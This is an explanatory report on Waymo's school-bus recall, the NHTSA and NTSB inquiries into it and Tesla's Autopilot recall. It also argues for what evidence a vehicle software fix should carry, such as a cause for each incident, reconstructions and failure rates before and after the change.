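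Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating an increase in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after the reports from Atlanta. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, which already had the update.

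The published counts do not match, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations | Incidents that Waymo linked to this behaviour, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district, cited by NHTSA | 19 incidents | Those documented in Austin before the recall |
| Austin school district, cited by Blad | 23 incidents | The same school year, up to late January 2026 |
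| Atlanta schools, cited by Blad | 9 violations | May 2025 to late January 2026 |

Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 incidents in an email asking Waymo whether it would stop operating around school hours, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. The Atlanta count starts three months before the software release that Waymo blamed, so any of those nine violations that happened before the release must have had a different cause.

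Waymo reported no collisions and noted that the sensors and software that detect people kept working while a car passed a bus. That remaining protection is relevant to the risk, but it does not remove the hazard. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

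### Incidents after the fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its update was sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January it had received at least four more violations in Austin, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports.

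NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these incidents. On the morning of 12 January, in clear weather, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus on an undivided road in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

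The November correction may have worked as Waymo described it, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was trying to clear the way. The car passed because a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's explanation of the cause could therefore be too narrow even if the correction was sound, since it covered one way the hazard could arise and missed another. NHTSA had asked about the other less than six weeks earlier, when it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed near a stopped school bus.

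The hazard may also arise in other ways. The car had to query whether the signals were active, which suggests that it could not always tell. In December, Waymo and the school district had discussed collecting data on different patterns of bus lights, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the January incident or the others. It is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (Audacy, 2026).

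On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The total number of incidents is confidential. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

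"Most" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and NHTSA's first investigation lasted almost another year. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 50 weeks, 60 per cent would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. The correction would have removed much of the hazard, though a good deal would remain. To calculate the rate properly, NHTSA needs the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, which it requested in December 2025.

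Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and do better than human drivers. He also praised the Austin district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers, which had exceeded 10,000 a year. Neither figure gives a comparable rate, because the violations Waymo knows about from bus cameras come from a few districts while the encounters are nationwide, and the human total does not include how often drivers met a bus and stopped.

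The NTSB's investigation was also still open in November. The NTSB cannot order a company to act, but it can establish causes and recommend changes. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write UL 4600, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026 (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). He thinks the recall did not fully address the problem. The incidents support him if the hazard is a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus for any reason, but Waymo may still be right about the narrower fault it named in the recall.

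### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it. On 12 December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla filed a recall of just over two million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with the agency's findings (Electrek, 2024). The recall's software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and it could suspend a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

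NHTSA opened a query into this remedy on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) states that the query concerns misuse, drivers' confusion about which mode the car is in, and use of Autopilot where it is not designed to work. The agency had learned of crashes after the update. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports at least 20 in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*. As with Waymo, the count means little unless we know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update.

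NHTSA's other reasons were more specific. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency tested cars with and without the update and could find no difference in when driver warnings began. F&I and Showroom's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) adds that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. These findings are stronger evidence than the crashes because they concern how the remedy is supposed to work. A more visible warning may still help an inattentive driver even if it comes no sooner than before, but Tesla would have to show that it does. Drivers who misuse the system are also the least likely to use an optional protection.

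Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles (98.8 per cent) had received the software remedy by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether their drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result of the query by late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

When a regulator closes an investigation, the maker could cite the decision as evidence that the risk is low, but the decision might not prove that the design addresses the hazard. In April 2026, NHTSA ended an inquiry into a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by remote control, citing Tesla's software fixes and the low frequency and severity of the incidents. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency also said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists.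 Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA closed another inquiry, which covered 695,000 Teslas, because of a low demonstrated hazard.

### What evidence a fix should carry

A fix is a new hazard claim about a changed system, so it needs its own evidence. Waymo's recall report gives a cause, a change and a date. It states that the correction passed validation but does not describe the tests. A fuller account would include the following:

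1. A cause for every known incident, with any unexplained ones listed openly.
2. A demonstration that the old software repeats the failure in a reconstruction of each incident and the new software does not.
3. Tests of other ways to reach the same hazard, including through remote staff.
4. A check for new hazards that the change might create.
5. Failure rates before and after the change, counted in the same way and with the number of encounters.

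The list of causes would have been particularly useful in the school bus case. If Waymo had matched each of the 19 Austin incidents to a cause, NHTSA could have seen how many the correction was supposed to prevent. Any incidents it was not supposed to prevent would have been a warning that another path existed. The reconstructions would help only with the paths that Waymo had recognised, so the tests also need variations such as different light patterns, a bus on a side street and a wrong answer from an assistant.

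The fix could create new hazards because the faulty behaviour came from a useful feature. A car that now stays still for a school bus might also stay still when an ambulance needs to get past. Waymo would need to test both situations together, since the two rules could pass separate tests and still conflict.

The failure rate is unusually easy to measure here. To support a limit of one violation in 1,000 encounters at 95 per cent confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no violations. Its fleet has thousands of encounters a week, so it could reach that number within a few weeks of term time. The company would have to check the recordings of all the encounters, not just those that led to a citation, and an outside reviewer should check a sample. If the software that failed to recognise a bus's signals also selected the recordings, it could leave out the encounters in which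 it failed.

A maker also has to decide what its vehicles may do while it collects this evidence. Waymo kept driving near Austin's schools during bus hours. But after problems with construction zones on freeways in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, began installing an update on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo cars from its freeways after a series of incidents in which they had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and filed another recall, for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy on 20 November.
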